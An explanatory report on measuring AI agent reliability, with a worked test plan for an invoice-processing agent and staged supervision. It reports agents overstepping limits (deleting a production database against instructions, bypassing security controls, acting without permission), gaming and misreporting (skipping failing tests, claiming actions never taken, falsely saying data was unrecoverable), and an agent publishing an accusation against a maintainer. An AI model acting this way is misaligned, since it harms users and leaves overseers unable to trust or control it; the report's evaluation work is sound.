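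More reasoning made no difference overall, because its effects on different models cancelled out. The rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Asking the user looks more promising, especially if the agent asks early enough. In 313 runs, an agent both asked the user something and committed a violation, but in 214 of these it asked only after the first violation. If those 214 are grouped with the runs in which the agent never asked, 2,034 runs remain in which it asked before doing anything unauthorised. About 5% of these went on to a violation, compared with 25% of all other runs. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that commits a violation in its first few steps has had little chance to ask. Agents may also ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user always knew the limits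 and never got tired of questions, so the researchers say they need studies with real users before they can call the benefit causal.

Agents could overstep much less often than 19.2% of the time in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known source of pressure, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain a malicious instruction. But they counted only the actions listed for each task and would have missed any others. They also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

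The violations seem to cluster in particular tasks, which should make them easier to find in testing. The researchers ran each of 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and scaffold. At least one violation occurred in 24% of these sets of three runs, compared with the roughly 47% expected if each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation.

Their tasks were short, limited to five minutes and 35 steps. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on longer jobs, in which they arrange care for a patient, and its results suggest that forgetting is only part of the problem. In 76% of runs, the agent read guidance on when it needed consent. Even so, 29% of those runs broke a permission rule, compared with 39% of runs in which the agent had not read the guidance. Some agents, for example, scheduled care without the patient's permission. They weren't breaking rules to save effort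 either, since runs that achieved every required outcome but broke a rule took 80 steps on average, while those that followed the rules took 56.

### What Reddit posts can and can't show

Benchmark designers can test only for failures they know about. To find others, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts describing an agent that handled a task in a way its user did not expect. The researchers sorted the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 types, a classification they call MANDATE.

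| Type of failure | Share of the 6,623 reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Working on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Taking consequential steps without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% |

The posts show that these failures happen to real users, and often show how they happen. One person asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. A company designing a trial can use the 23 types as a checklist.

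But the posts can't show how often agents fail. About 2.7% of them describe a failure, but this is not a failure rate, because many of the rest are not about a particular task. People are also more likely to write about an agent that wiped a folder than about one that did as they asked. In a check against human judgements, the model that sorted the posts was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

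Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, and the results confirm that the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common a failure is. Each person read about five types of failure and said which ones they had experienced. The ranking of failure types by frequency on Reddit had almost no correlation with their ranking in the survey (0.03). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it.

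The survey is limited because only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, 45% of the participants worked in software engineering, and participants could report only the failures they had noticed. This last limit matters most for the worst failures, since participants tended to rate the more severe types as harder to notice. Five of 17 people said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, and the true number could be higher. One participant stopped trusting an agent's summaries after it changed more code than the participant had wanted, and now reviews every change.

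### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database, even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. A production database is the live version, which developers usually keep separate from the copy they work on. Lemkin's held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it.

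Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. He said Replit was starting to separate development and production databases automatically. This is a stronger safeguard than Lemkin's instruction, because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it even if it fails to follow the instruction.

The agent's second mistake could have been as harmful as the first. If Lemkin had believed the data was gone, he might have spent weeks rebuilding it.

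The same thing can happen in a routine clean-up. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 study of coding agents, led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, in which Claude Code deleted every file it could see, including the only copy of a file containing production passwords and keys. This was a test, so nobody lost anything.

### Frequency and severity

Zhang and colleagues count a needlessly archived newsletter and a leaked medical record as one violation each. That makes sense for measuring whether agents respect limits, but an employer also needs to know what the violations cost. The expected loss is

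number of jobs × (chance of a minor violation × its cost + chance of a severe violation × its cost).

The table compares two invented agents that each process 1,000 inboxes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violations, at $5 each | 200 | 20 |
| Severe violations, at $40,000 each | 0 | 1 |
| Share of jobs with a violation | 20% | 2.1% |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $40,100 |

Agent B looks almost ten times as safe by its rate of violations, but it does 40 times as much damage. A single average can hide this difference, so the Princeton researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score.

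A trial is unlikely to reveal the problem with agent B. If one job in 1,000 ends in a severe violation, a trial of 100 jobs has a 90% chance of containing none. The employer would need about 3,000 jobs without a severe violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Reducing the cost of a violation is often easier than running such a long trial. If a working backup reduced the cost of a severe violation to $500, agent B's expected loss would fall to $600, and it would become the better choice.

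Backups can't undo some kinds of harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a software maintainer who rejected an agent's code because an AI wrote it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its owner can delete the post, but can't make readers forget it. Expected loss also treats a certain loss of $40 per job as equal to a one in 1,000 chance of losing $40,000, but the second is worse for a small firm that could not survive losing $40,000.

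An employer can still learn something about the risk of rare disasters from minor violations. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks in which an unauthorised action was directly harmful in one version and not in the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. So there is little evidence that agents become much more careful when the stakes are higher. If an agent archives promotional emails without permission, the employer should not assume that it wouldn't do the same to a contract.

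### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the release in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

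According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. Suppose an agent has to update a spreadsheet but can't open the file. A lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one might upload the file to an outside website that can convert it. A test that counts only finished spreadsheets would score the persistent agent higher, even if it had uploaded confidential salary data.

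When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, it reported results from a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations in only 10.5% to 19.9% of runs, so these rates depend heavily on the tasks.

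On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. Less than three weeks later, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1. A customer who had approved GPT-6 Astra because of its perfect score would have been wrong to approve GPT-6.1 without another test.

The press accounts give neither the model's failure rates nor the threshold it missed, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself. But the decision had a commercial cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, while OpenAI was competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers.

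## Testing an agent for one job, worked through from start to finish

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, its own product, against its own standard. A company that wants to use an agent in its accounts department needs a test based on its own work, and is unlikely to find one among the published benchmarks. Wang and colleagues compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the work people do in 1,016 US occupations. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics (mostly programming), a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management work is about 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%.

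The benchmarks also test a narrow range of skills. They focus mostly on finding information and working with computers, which make up only about 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but almost absent from the benchmarks. Only 8.5% of the examples involve more than three fields of work. A language model sorted the tasks, and two people who checked a sample of 90 agreed with it about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues think developers favour fields where tasks are easy to describe and results are easy to verify.

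### The job and its costly mistakes

This example uses an invented plumbing wholesaler, with invented figures and test results. The company receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month, and its clerks spend about six minutes on each, or 400 hours a month. It wants an agent to match each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, enter it in the accounting system, and either schedule the payment or hold the invoice for a clerk. At the end of each month, the agent should also prepare ten slides for the board on what the company spent and why spending changed.

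The finance director starts by listing what could go wrong.

| Mistake | Average cost | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an invoice that was in order | $5 | Yes |
| Entering the wrong account code or payment date | $20 | Yes |
| Paying twice, paying the wrong amount or paying for missing goods | $100 after recoveries | Usually |
| Paying a fraudster who sent false bank details | $25,000 | Rarely |
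| Putting a wrong figure in the slides | Depends on the decision it affects | Only if someone notices |

She calls the mistakes in the third and fourth rows serious errors. She can accept losses of up to $4,000 a month from the errors that cost $100 each. That is 40 errors in 4,000 invoices, so the limit for serious errors is 1%. A single fraud error costs $25,000, so that limit would be far too loose for fraud, which needs a separate test.

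### Setting the pass mark first

An invoice passes if the accounting system shows the right supplier, amount, tax, account code and payment date, or a hold for the right reason, and the agent has changed nothing else. The slides pass if every figure matches the accounts, the explanations follow from the figures, and the finance director would send them to the board without changes.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two of the wholesaler's accountants apply the standard to 20 old invoices. They disagree about three, all from suppliers who charged slightly more than the agreed price. The company decides to accept differences under $2 and adds this rule to both the agent's instructions and the grading guide. If the rule were only in the grading guide, the agent could fail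 for breaking a rule it had never seen. Anthropic describes this problem in Terminal-Bench, a programming benchmark, where an agent could fail because a test looked for a file in a location the task hadn't specified.

The company writes down every pass mark before the first run. If it waited for the results and the agent got 93% of invoices right, a manager keen to use the agent might set the pass mark at 90% so that it passed.

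### Held-out invoices, ordinary and awkward

The people configuring the agent get 50 old invoices to practise on, in line with Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough to find obvious faults early in development but too few to measure a low failure rate. The test uses different invoices that the configurers never see, so they can't write instructions that work only on the test invoices.

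The invoices are also private, so no developer is likely to have trained a model on them. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that a trustworthy test needs data that models have never seen.

The company draws 500 invoices at random from the past year. These show how the agent does on the usual mix of work, but they include few rare cases. If one invoice in 200 announces new bank details, a sample of this size will contain two or three of them on average, and there is an 8% chance it will contain none. The company therefore adds 80 awkward invoices, 20 each of credit notes, invoices in foreign currencies, invoices for part deliveries, and invoices that cover several purchase orders.

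It reports the random and awkward invoices separately. If the agent got 98% of the random ones right and 80% of the awkward ones, the combined score would be 95.5%, but that score would apply to a mix of invoices the company never receives.

The clerks' old entries can't serve as the answer key because clerks make mistakes too. So the two accountants work out the right entry for each invoice without seeing what the clerk entered, then settle any disagreements. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a worked guide to automating receipt processing, notes that real projects often start, like this one, without clean, labelled data.

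### Testing the system that will do the work

The agent in the test has the same model version, scaffold, instructions, tools and permissions as the one the company plans to use. It works in a copy of the accounting system that sends no real payments or emails.

The copied ledger already shows how a clerk handled each old invoice, so an agent that searched it could reuse the clerk's entry. To prevent this, the wholesaler restores the ledger before each run to its state on the day the invoice arrived. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, recommends removing traces of the solution in this way and adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. The wholesaler's hidden check compares all supplier records before and after each run, which would reveal a change that no invoice called for.

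NIST also found problems with its own rules. In one cybersecurity test, it had told agents not to look up additional information about a software flaw. Its staff later changed the rule to allow agents to download the software's source code, which they decided was reasonable because human researchers do the same. The wholesaler could make a similar mistake by telling the agent not to contact anyone, even though it wants the agent to ask a clerk about doubtful invoices.

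The company also needs to know how the agent reached its correct answers. An agent that copies the account code from a supplier's previous invoice will usually be right until the supplier sells the company something new. Reading the logs would reveal this. NIST uses several AI reviewers for long logs. It first set them to flag too much, so that people could check the flags and refine the criteria. NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating.

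### The clerks as a baseline, and blind grading

If the agent gets 97% of invoices right, the company can't tell whether that is good without knowing how often the clerks are right. The accounting system keeps each clerk's first entry, so the company can easily work out the baseline for the 500 random invoices. For the slides, the company uses the ones its analyst made in the past 12 months as the baseline. The comparison favours people slightly, because a clerk could phone a supplier about an unclear invoice and the agent can only ask in writing.

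A program compares every ledger entry with the answer key. Because an entry that differs from the key may still be acceptable, the accountants then examine each mismatch, without knowing whether it came from the agent or a clerk. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test, as written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Someone who knows the job should judge whether an employer would welcome such a solution.

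The company puts both sets of slides in the same template and removes the names. The finance director and a senior accountant then grade the slides and trace every figure back to the ledger.

When the agent puts an invoice on hold, it writes the clerk a short explanation, and the company would like to use a language model to grade these messages. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises checking an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The accountants grade 120 messages and find 100 good and 20 bad. The automated grader agrees with them on 111 of the 120, or 92.5%, but it accepts six of the 20 bad ones. Like the judge on the Remote Labor Index, it accepts too much bad work, so the accountants grade the messages themselves.

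### How many invoices are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is f, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent has no failures in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 14%. An agent that fails one time in seven could pass such a test about once in 20 tries. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 runs without a failure. For a large number of failure-free runs, n, the limit is close to 3/n.

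If the company wants to allow a failure or two, it needs a larger sample.

| To show a failure rate below | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 tasks | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The finance director wants to show that serious errors are below 1%, so with 500 random invoices she can allow at most one. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would make two or more serious errors and fail 71% of the time. Failing therefore means only that the company hasn't shown that the agent is below the limit.

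The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble those in the sample. If the company starts importing from a country with different tax rules, the result doesn't cover invoices from that country.

A year of past work provides only 12 sets of slides for the test, and even if all 12 passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. The company can't justify sending the agent's slides to the board unchecked on the basis of this test.

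### Ten runs of thirty invoices

The company could save its accountants a lot of work by writing an answer key for only 30 invoices and running the agent ten times on each. This would also produce 300 results, but they would be much less useful for predicting how the agent handles new invoices.

Suppose 2% of the company's invoices cover several purchase orders, and the agent always fails on those and gets everything else right. A random set of 30 invoices has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. The agent would then succeed in all 300 runs, and the company would conclude that its failure rate was below 1% when it was really 2%. With 300 different invoices, the chance of missing the problem would be 0.2%.

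A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much repeated runs are worth. With n tasks and m runs of each, the results are worth about as much as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. If ρ is zero, because every task is equally hard, the 300 runs count in full. If ρ is 1, because the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, they are worth only 30. At 0.5 they are worth about 55.

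NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same distinction between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on the wider range of similar questions. Repeating the test improves the estimate for the fixed set, but uncertainty about the wider range also depends on how many questions the test includes. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differ clearly on the fixed set, but the difference is no longer clear once the analysis accounts for the choice of questions.

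Scores on two tests can also vary in different ways even when their averages match. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic test, their results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. If a wholesaler's agent behaved as the models did on the table problems, the wholesaler would learn more from testing new invoices than from repeating old ones.

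The agent may handle the same invoice differently each time, so the wholesaler still needs repeated runs. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives this variability as the reason traditional software testing is not enough for AI. The wholesaler runs the agent five times on each of 60 invoices to measure consistency, and once on each of the 500 invoices to estimate the rate of serious errors.

### Different wording, bad scans and failing tools

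The company then reruns the same 60 invoices with one thing changed at a time:

- the instruction, rewritten as a clerk in a hurry might type it;
- the file, which becomes a crooked scan or a phone photo, some with the columns in a different order;
- the accounting system, which returns errors or doesn't respond.

Like Princeton, the company compares the agent's success under each change with its success under normal conditions. To find out what to fix, it also looks at which invoices the agent got right under normal conditions but wrong under a change.

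If the accounting system accepts a payment but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees only an error. If it then sends the payment again, the supplier is paid twice. The test should therefore include tool failures both before and after the system accepts a payment. A careful agent will check the ledger before trying again. If the scaffold automatically retries failed requests, the simulated fault has to last longer than the retries, or the agent will never encounter it.

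### Invoices the agent should hold

The company prepares 60 invoices for which the agent should stop and ask, and 60 similar ones that it should pay.

| The agent should hold | The agent should pay |
|---|---|
| New bank details, with no confirmation | New bank details that a clerk has confirmed by phone |
| An old invoice sent again under a new number | A genuine repeat order for the same goods |
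| Goods that the warehouse has not recorded | Goods recorded under the supplier's former name |

Anthropic recommends including both kinds of case, because testing only one kind encourages one-sided behaviour. An agent that held every invoice would pass all the cases in the left column but be useless. The company testing the agent has seen only a handful of real frauds, so its staff create most of the 30 cases with unconfirmed bank details by altering genuine invoices, and they may miss methods a real fraudster would use.

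The company sets explicit rules for when to hold an invoice instead of relying on the agent to recognize cases it can't handle, because agents' confidence is a poor guide to their mistakes. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by the researchers behind the Princeton reliability tests, concludes that such agents can't appropriately refer difficult cases to a person. An agent can still follow a clear rule, such as never paying into an unconfirmed account, without estimating its own chance of failure.

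Even a perfect result here would leave too much risk. An agent that correctly held all 60 cases could still miss up to 4.9% of such cases. If ten fraudsters a year try to change a supplier's bank details, the expected annual loss could reach about $12,000.

### Results and decision

| Test | Pass mark, fixed in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random invoices | At least 95% right, at most one serious error | 487 right (97.4%), one serious error | Pass |
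| The clerks on the same 500 | None (baseline) | 481 right (96.2%), three serious errors | |
| Credit notes | 17 of 20 | 18 | Pass |
| Foreign currencies | 17 of 20 | 19 | Pass |
| Part deliveries | 17 of 20 | 20 | Pass |
| Several purchase orders | 17 of 20 | 11 | Fail |
| 60 invoices, five runs each | At least 51 right in all five runs | 54 | Pass |
| The same 60, reworded instruction | At least 56 right (59 under normal conditions) | 58 | Pass |
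| The same 60, scans and photos | At least 56 right | 51 | Fail |
| The same 60, failing tools | At least 56 right, no double payments | 57, no double payments | Pass |
| 60 invoices to hold | All 60 held | 58 held, two payments to unconfirmed accounts | Fail |
| 60 similar invoices to pay | At most six held | Four held | Pass |
| 12 sets of slides | At least 11 accepted | Nine accepted (analyst: 11) | Fail |

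On ordinary invoices the agent did at least as well as the clerks. It made one serious error and they made three. That difference could easily be luck, but one error in 500 invoices is enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent's serious error rate is below 1%. A company that looked only at the top row would have deployed an agent that would pay some fraudsters.

The company does not approve the agent as tested. It makes four changes:

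- The accounting software now blocks any payment to an unconfirmed account, whatever the agent decides.
- Invoices that cover several purchase orders go to a clerk.
- So do scans and photos. Together with the invoices for several orders, they make up about 7% of the total.
- The agent drafts the slides, but the analyst checks every figure. In two of the rejected sets, the agent had added credit notes to spending when it should have subtracted them. In the third, it blamed a price rise that no record supported.

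The company chose the agent's new rules after seeing where it failed, so deleting the failed invoices from the old results could make the new arrangement look better than it is. The company instead tests it on 300 unused invoices of the kinds the agent will still handle, and on 60 new ones that the agent should hold. This time there are no serious errors, so the 95% limit is again just under 1%. The agent or the software stops all 60 payments. The agent can move on to shadow running, but it is not yet ready to pay suppliers on its own.

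The company also has to record every round of testing. An agent with a true serious error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 invoices without making one. If the company keeps changing small details and drawing new samples, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result in ten rounds. Reporting only that result would hide the rounds in which the agent failed.

### How this compares with published guidance

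No official guide covers this whole procedure. The closest American one is a voluntary draft on automated benchmarks, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. It comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its intended readers include companies that use AI as well as those that build it. The draft has three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The wholesaler follows the same order but has to write its own benchmark.

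Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives too little attention to reliability and treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, and says evaluators should vary the conditions, record agents' confidence and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. It also says that any claim about an agent should specify whether a person will review its output. The wholesaler does most of this, but it does not ask the agent for confidence scores, because its holds depend on fixed rules.

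In their submission on agent security, the same researchers recommend setting thresholds according to what is at stake. They suggest that autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure will probably require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and say no current agent comes close. Showing a 99.999% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure. Few employers could run such a test, so at that level they would need safeguards that don't depend on the agent being right.

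Defense One (2026) reports on a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments by 22 February on a draft about uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what a person can already do. Neither would show whether the wholesaler's agent can handle invoices unsupervised.

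The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026 on behalf of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, leaves tests of agents to other documents, but much of its advice applies to those tests too. It warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score. This would happen if the wholesaler checked its slides only for arithmetic and ignored the explanations.

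The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance, which is the same principle as fixing the pass mark first. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only processes supplier invoices would normally not count as high-risk. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for evidence that their evaluations are sound, reproducible and relevant to real conditions. The wholesaler still needs to run its own test, even if the model's developer complies with the code.

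The guides from Anthropic and OpenAI are the most practical, and Anthropic's covers much of what the wholesaler does. Both guides are mainly meant to help teams build and improve agents, so they give less guidance on when to reject one. Both companies also earn money when customers use their models. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no definitive process yet for testing AI on one organisation's work.

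### What the test costs

Many managers will object that this is far too much work. For the wholesaler, the staff time adds up as follows.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two accountants writing the answer key for 500 invoices, at four minutes each | 67 |
| Preparing 200 awkward, hold and look-alike cases | 50 |
| Two graders checking 24 sets of slides | 72 |
| Copying the accounting system and reading logs | 40 |
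| Retesting after the changes | 55 |
| Total | 284 |

The test also needs about 1,550 agent runs, which would cost under $800 at 50 cents each. It takes less time than the 400 hours the clerks spend on invoices every month, and the company can reuse many of the cases to test the next model.

An agent that is not good enough will often fail well before the end of the 500 random invoices, because the test can stop at its second serious error. An agent with a serious error rate of 5% has a 72% chance of failing within the first 50. Stopping early because an agent is doing well would not be justified, since a short run of successes is weak evidence.

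The objection is sound for a small firm with 100 invoices a month. Its clerk spends ten hours a month on them, so the firm would need more than two years to recover the time spent on a 284-hour test, even if the agent then did all the work. This firm should keep a person approving every payment and run a much smaller test to see whether the agent saves time. The table shows how the cost of a mistake can determine the size of the test.

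| Job | Tasks | Hours for two experts to write the key | What a result with no failures shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that someone will read anyway | 30 | 4 | Failure rate below 10% |
| Entries that are cheap to correct | 60 | 8 | Below 5% |
| Routine payments | 300 | 40 | Below 1% |
| Actions that could ruin the firm | 3,000 | 400 | Below 0.1% |

For jobs in the bottom row, restricting what the agent can do usually achieves more for the effort than running a larger test. The wholesaler's block on unconfirmed accounts may take a programmer a day to build. The company would have to invent about 3,000 convincing frauds to show by testing alone that the agent misses fewer than one false bank change in 1,000.

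## From a passed test to work without close supervision

The plumbing wholesaler's agent has passed its second test, but only on old invoices in a copy of the accounting system. The company still has to find out whether the agent does as well on new invoices, and whether the clerks will notice if it doesn't. The company therefore reduces supervision in stages and decides in advance which results will move the agent forward or back.

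### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent may do | Move on after | Move back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Make entries in a copy of the ledger | A full month with serious errors in under 1% of invoices | A month at 1% or more, which means changing the agent and testing it again |
| Review of every entry | Prepare entries for a clerk to approve | Another month under 1%, with clerks catching at least 80% of planted errors | A month at 1% or more |
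| Review of selected entries | Make routine entries and schedule payments that a clerk can cancel for three days | At most one serious error in 500 checked entries that no clerk had approved | Three serious errors in a month's sample of 200 |
| Sampling | The same for every invoice it handles | (last stage) | Three serious errors in a month's sample of 200 |

During shadow running, a clerk enters each invoice as usual without seeing the agent's version, and an accountant settles any disagreement. The accountant also checks some entries where the two agree, because they may have made the same mistake. This stage tests the agent on cases that old invoices don't include, such as this month's new suppliers. But nobody answers the agent's questions and no supplier reacts to its payments, so the company can't yet see how the agent handles the results of its own actions.

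In the second stage, the agent's entries take effect only after a clerk approves them. If approving an invoice takes two minutes, compared with six to enter one, clerks will spend about 123 hours a month approving the roughly 3,700 invoices the agent handles. In the third stage, clerks approve only invoices over $2,000 and those from new suppliers. In the last stage, they check 200 random entries each month after the entries have taken effect.

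At first the agent can take only actions that the company can undo. A clerk can reverse a ledger entry, and the company can reverse a payment during the three-day delay. The agent never gets permission to change a supplier's bank details. The accounting software enforces these limits, because an agent can lose an instruction, as one did when it deleted Summer Yue's email.

The thresholds for moving the agent back are a compromise between catching problems early and keeping a good agent in place. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, a monthly sample of 200 has an 8% chance of containing three or more, which would send a good agent back unnecessarily. If the rate has risen to 3%, the chance is 94%. Sending the agent back after a single error would catch problems sooner, but it would also send back the good agent in about 63% of months. However, a single payment to a fraudster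 is enough to stop all payments by the agent.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose an agent gets 90 of every 100 outputs right. A reviewer checks all 100, catches 70% of the errors and corrects them. She fixes seven of the ten errors, so 97 outputs are right in the end, provided she doesn't spoil any that were already correct. In general,

final reliability = a + (1 − a)d − as,

where a is the agent's success rate, d is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of correct work that she spoils. The table shows how the result changes with the reviewer and with the choice of what to review.

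| What the reviewer does | Final reliability |
|---|---|
| Checks everything, corrects 70% of errors | 97% |
| Checks everything, corrects 40% of errors | 94% |
| Checks everything, corrects 70% of errors, spoils 2% of correct work | 95.2% |
| Checks a random half, corrects 70% of the errors there | 93.5% |
| Checks a half that contains eight of the ten errors, corrects 70% of them | 95.6% |

The last two rows take the same amount of work. The difference comes from knowing where the errors are likely to be.

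### Choosing what to review

An oversight policy is the rule for which of an agent's outputs a person must review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method for finding the cheapest policy that meets a chosen level of reliability. Most of the researchers are at Scale AI. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

Chatrath and colleagues designed the method for any office work but tested it only on auditing medical records. A typical question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the right blood tests in the patient's record, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also states how confident it is. They ran 16 systems on 750 such cases.

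The policies they compared all have the same form. If the agent's confidence is at or above a threshold, the organisation accepts the answer. Otherwise a clinician reviews it. The reliability of the agent and clinician together is

R = ca + (1 − c)h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that sends the fewest cases to review and still meets the target.

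The researchers set the target at 76% and applied the method to each system as follows.

1. Run the agent once on every case and save its answers and confidence. The threshold applies only after the agent has finished, so the same runs can be used to try out every threshold.
2. On a random half of the cases, find the cheapest threshold that gives a reliability of at least 81%. The extra five points are there because a threshold that looks good on one set of cases tends to do worse on another.
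3. Fix the threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases.
4. Calculate a 95% lower confidence limit for the reliability on those cases. The system qualifies only if this limit is at least 76%.

On the held-out half, across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% did without it. At the 76% target, GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but it did not qualify because its lower limit was 72.5%. An organisation that relied on the estimate alone would have picked it because it needed the least review.

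### Similar scores, different amounts of review

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without help, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. The fourth row of the table is calculated from the researchers' other figures.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review, first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.68 | 0.60 |
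| Cases sent to review, second half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| 95% lower limit | 82.6% | 79.7% |

Sonnet 5 was better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence, so more of the cases sent to the clinician needed correcting. If the cases had been chosen at random, the clinician would have had to review nearly half of either system's cases to reach the 81% that the researchers required on the first half. Choosing them by confidence cut that work by about two fifths for Sonnet 5 and by less than one fifth for GPT-5.4.

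The exact gap depends partly on luck, because some systems report only a few levels of confidence, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five levels and could qualify only by sending every case to review. The comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is more trustworthy, because the researchers chose the pair before looking at the second half, and Sonnet 5 was more reliable there despite having less review.

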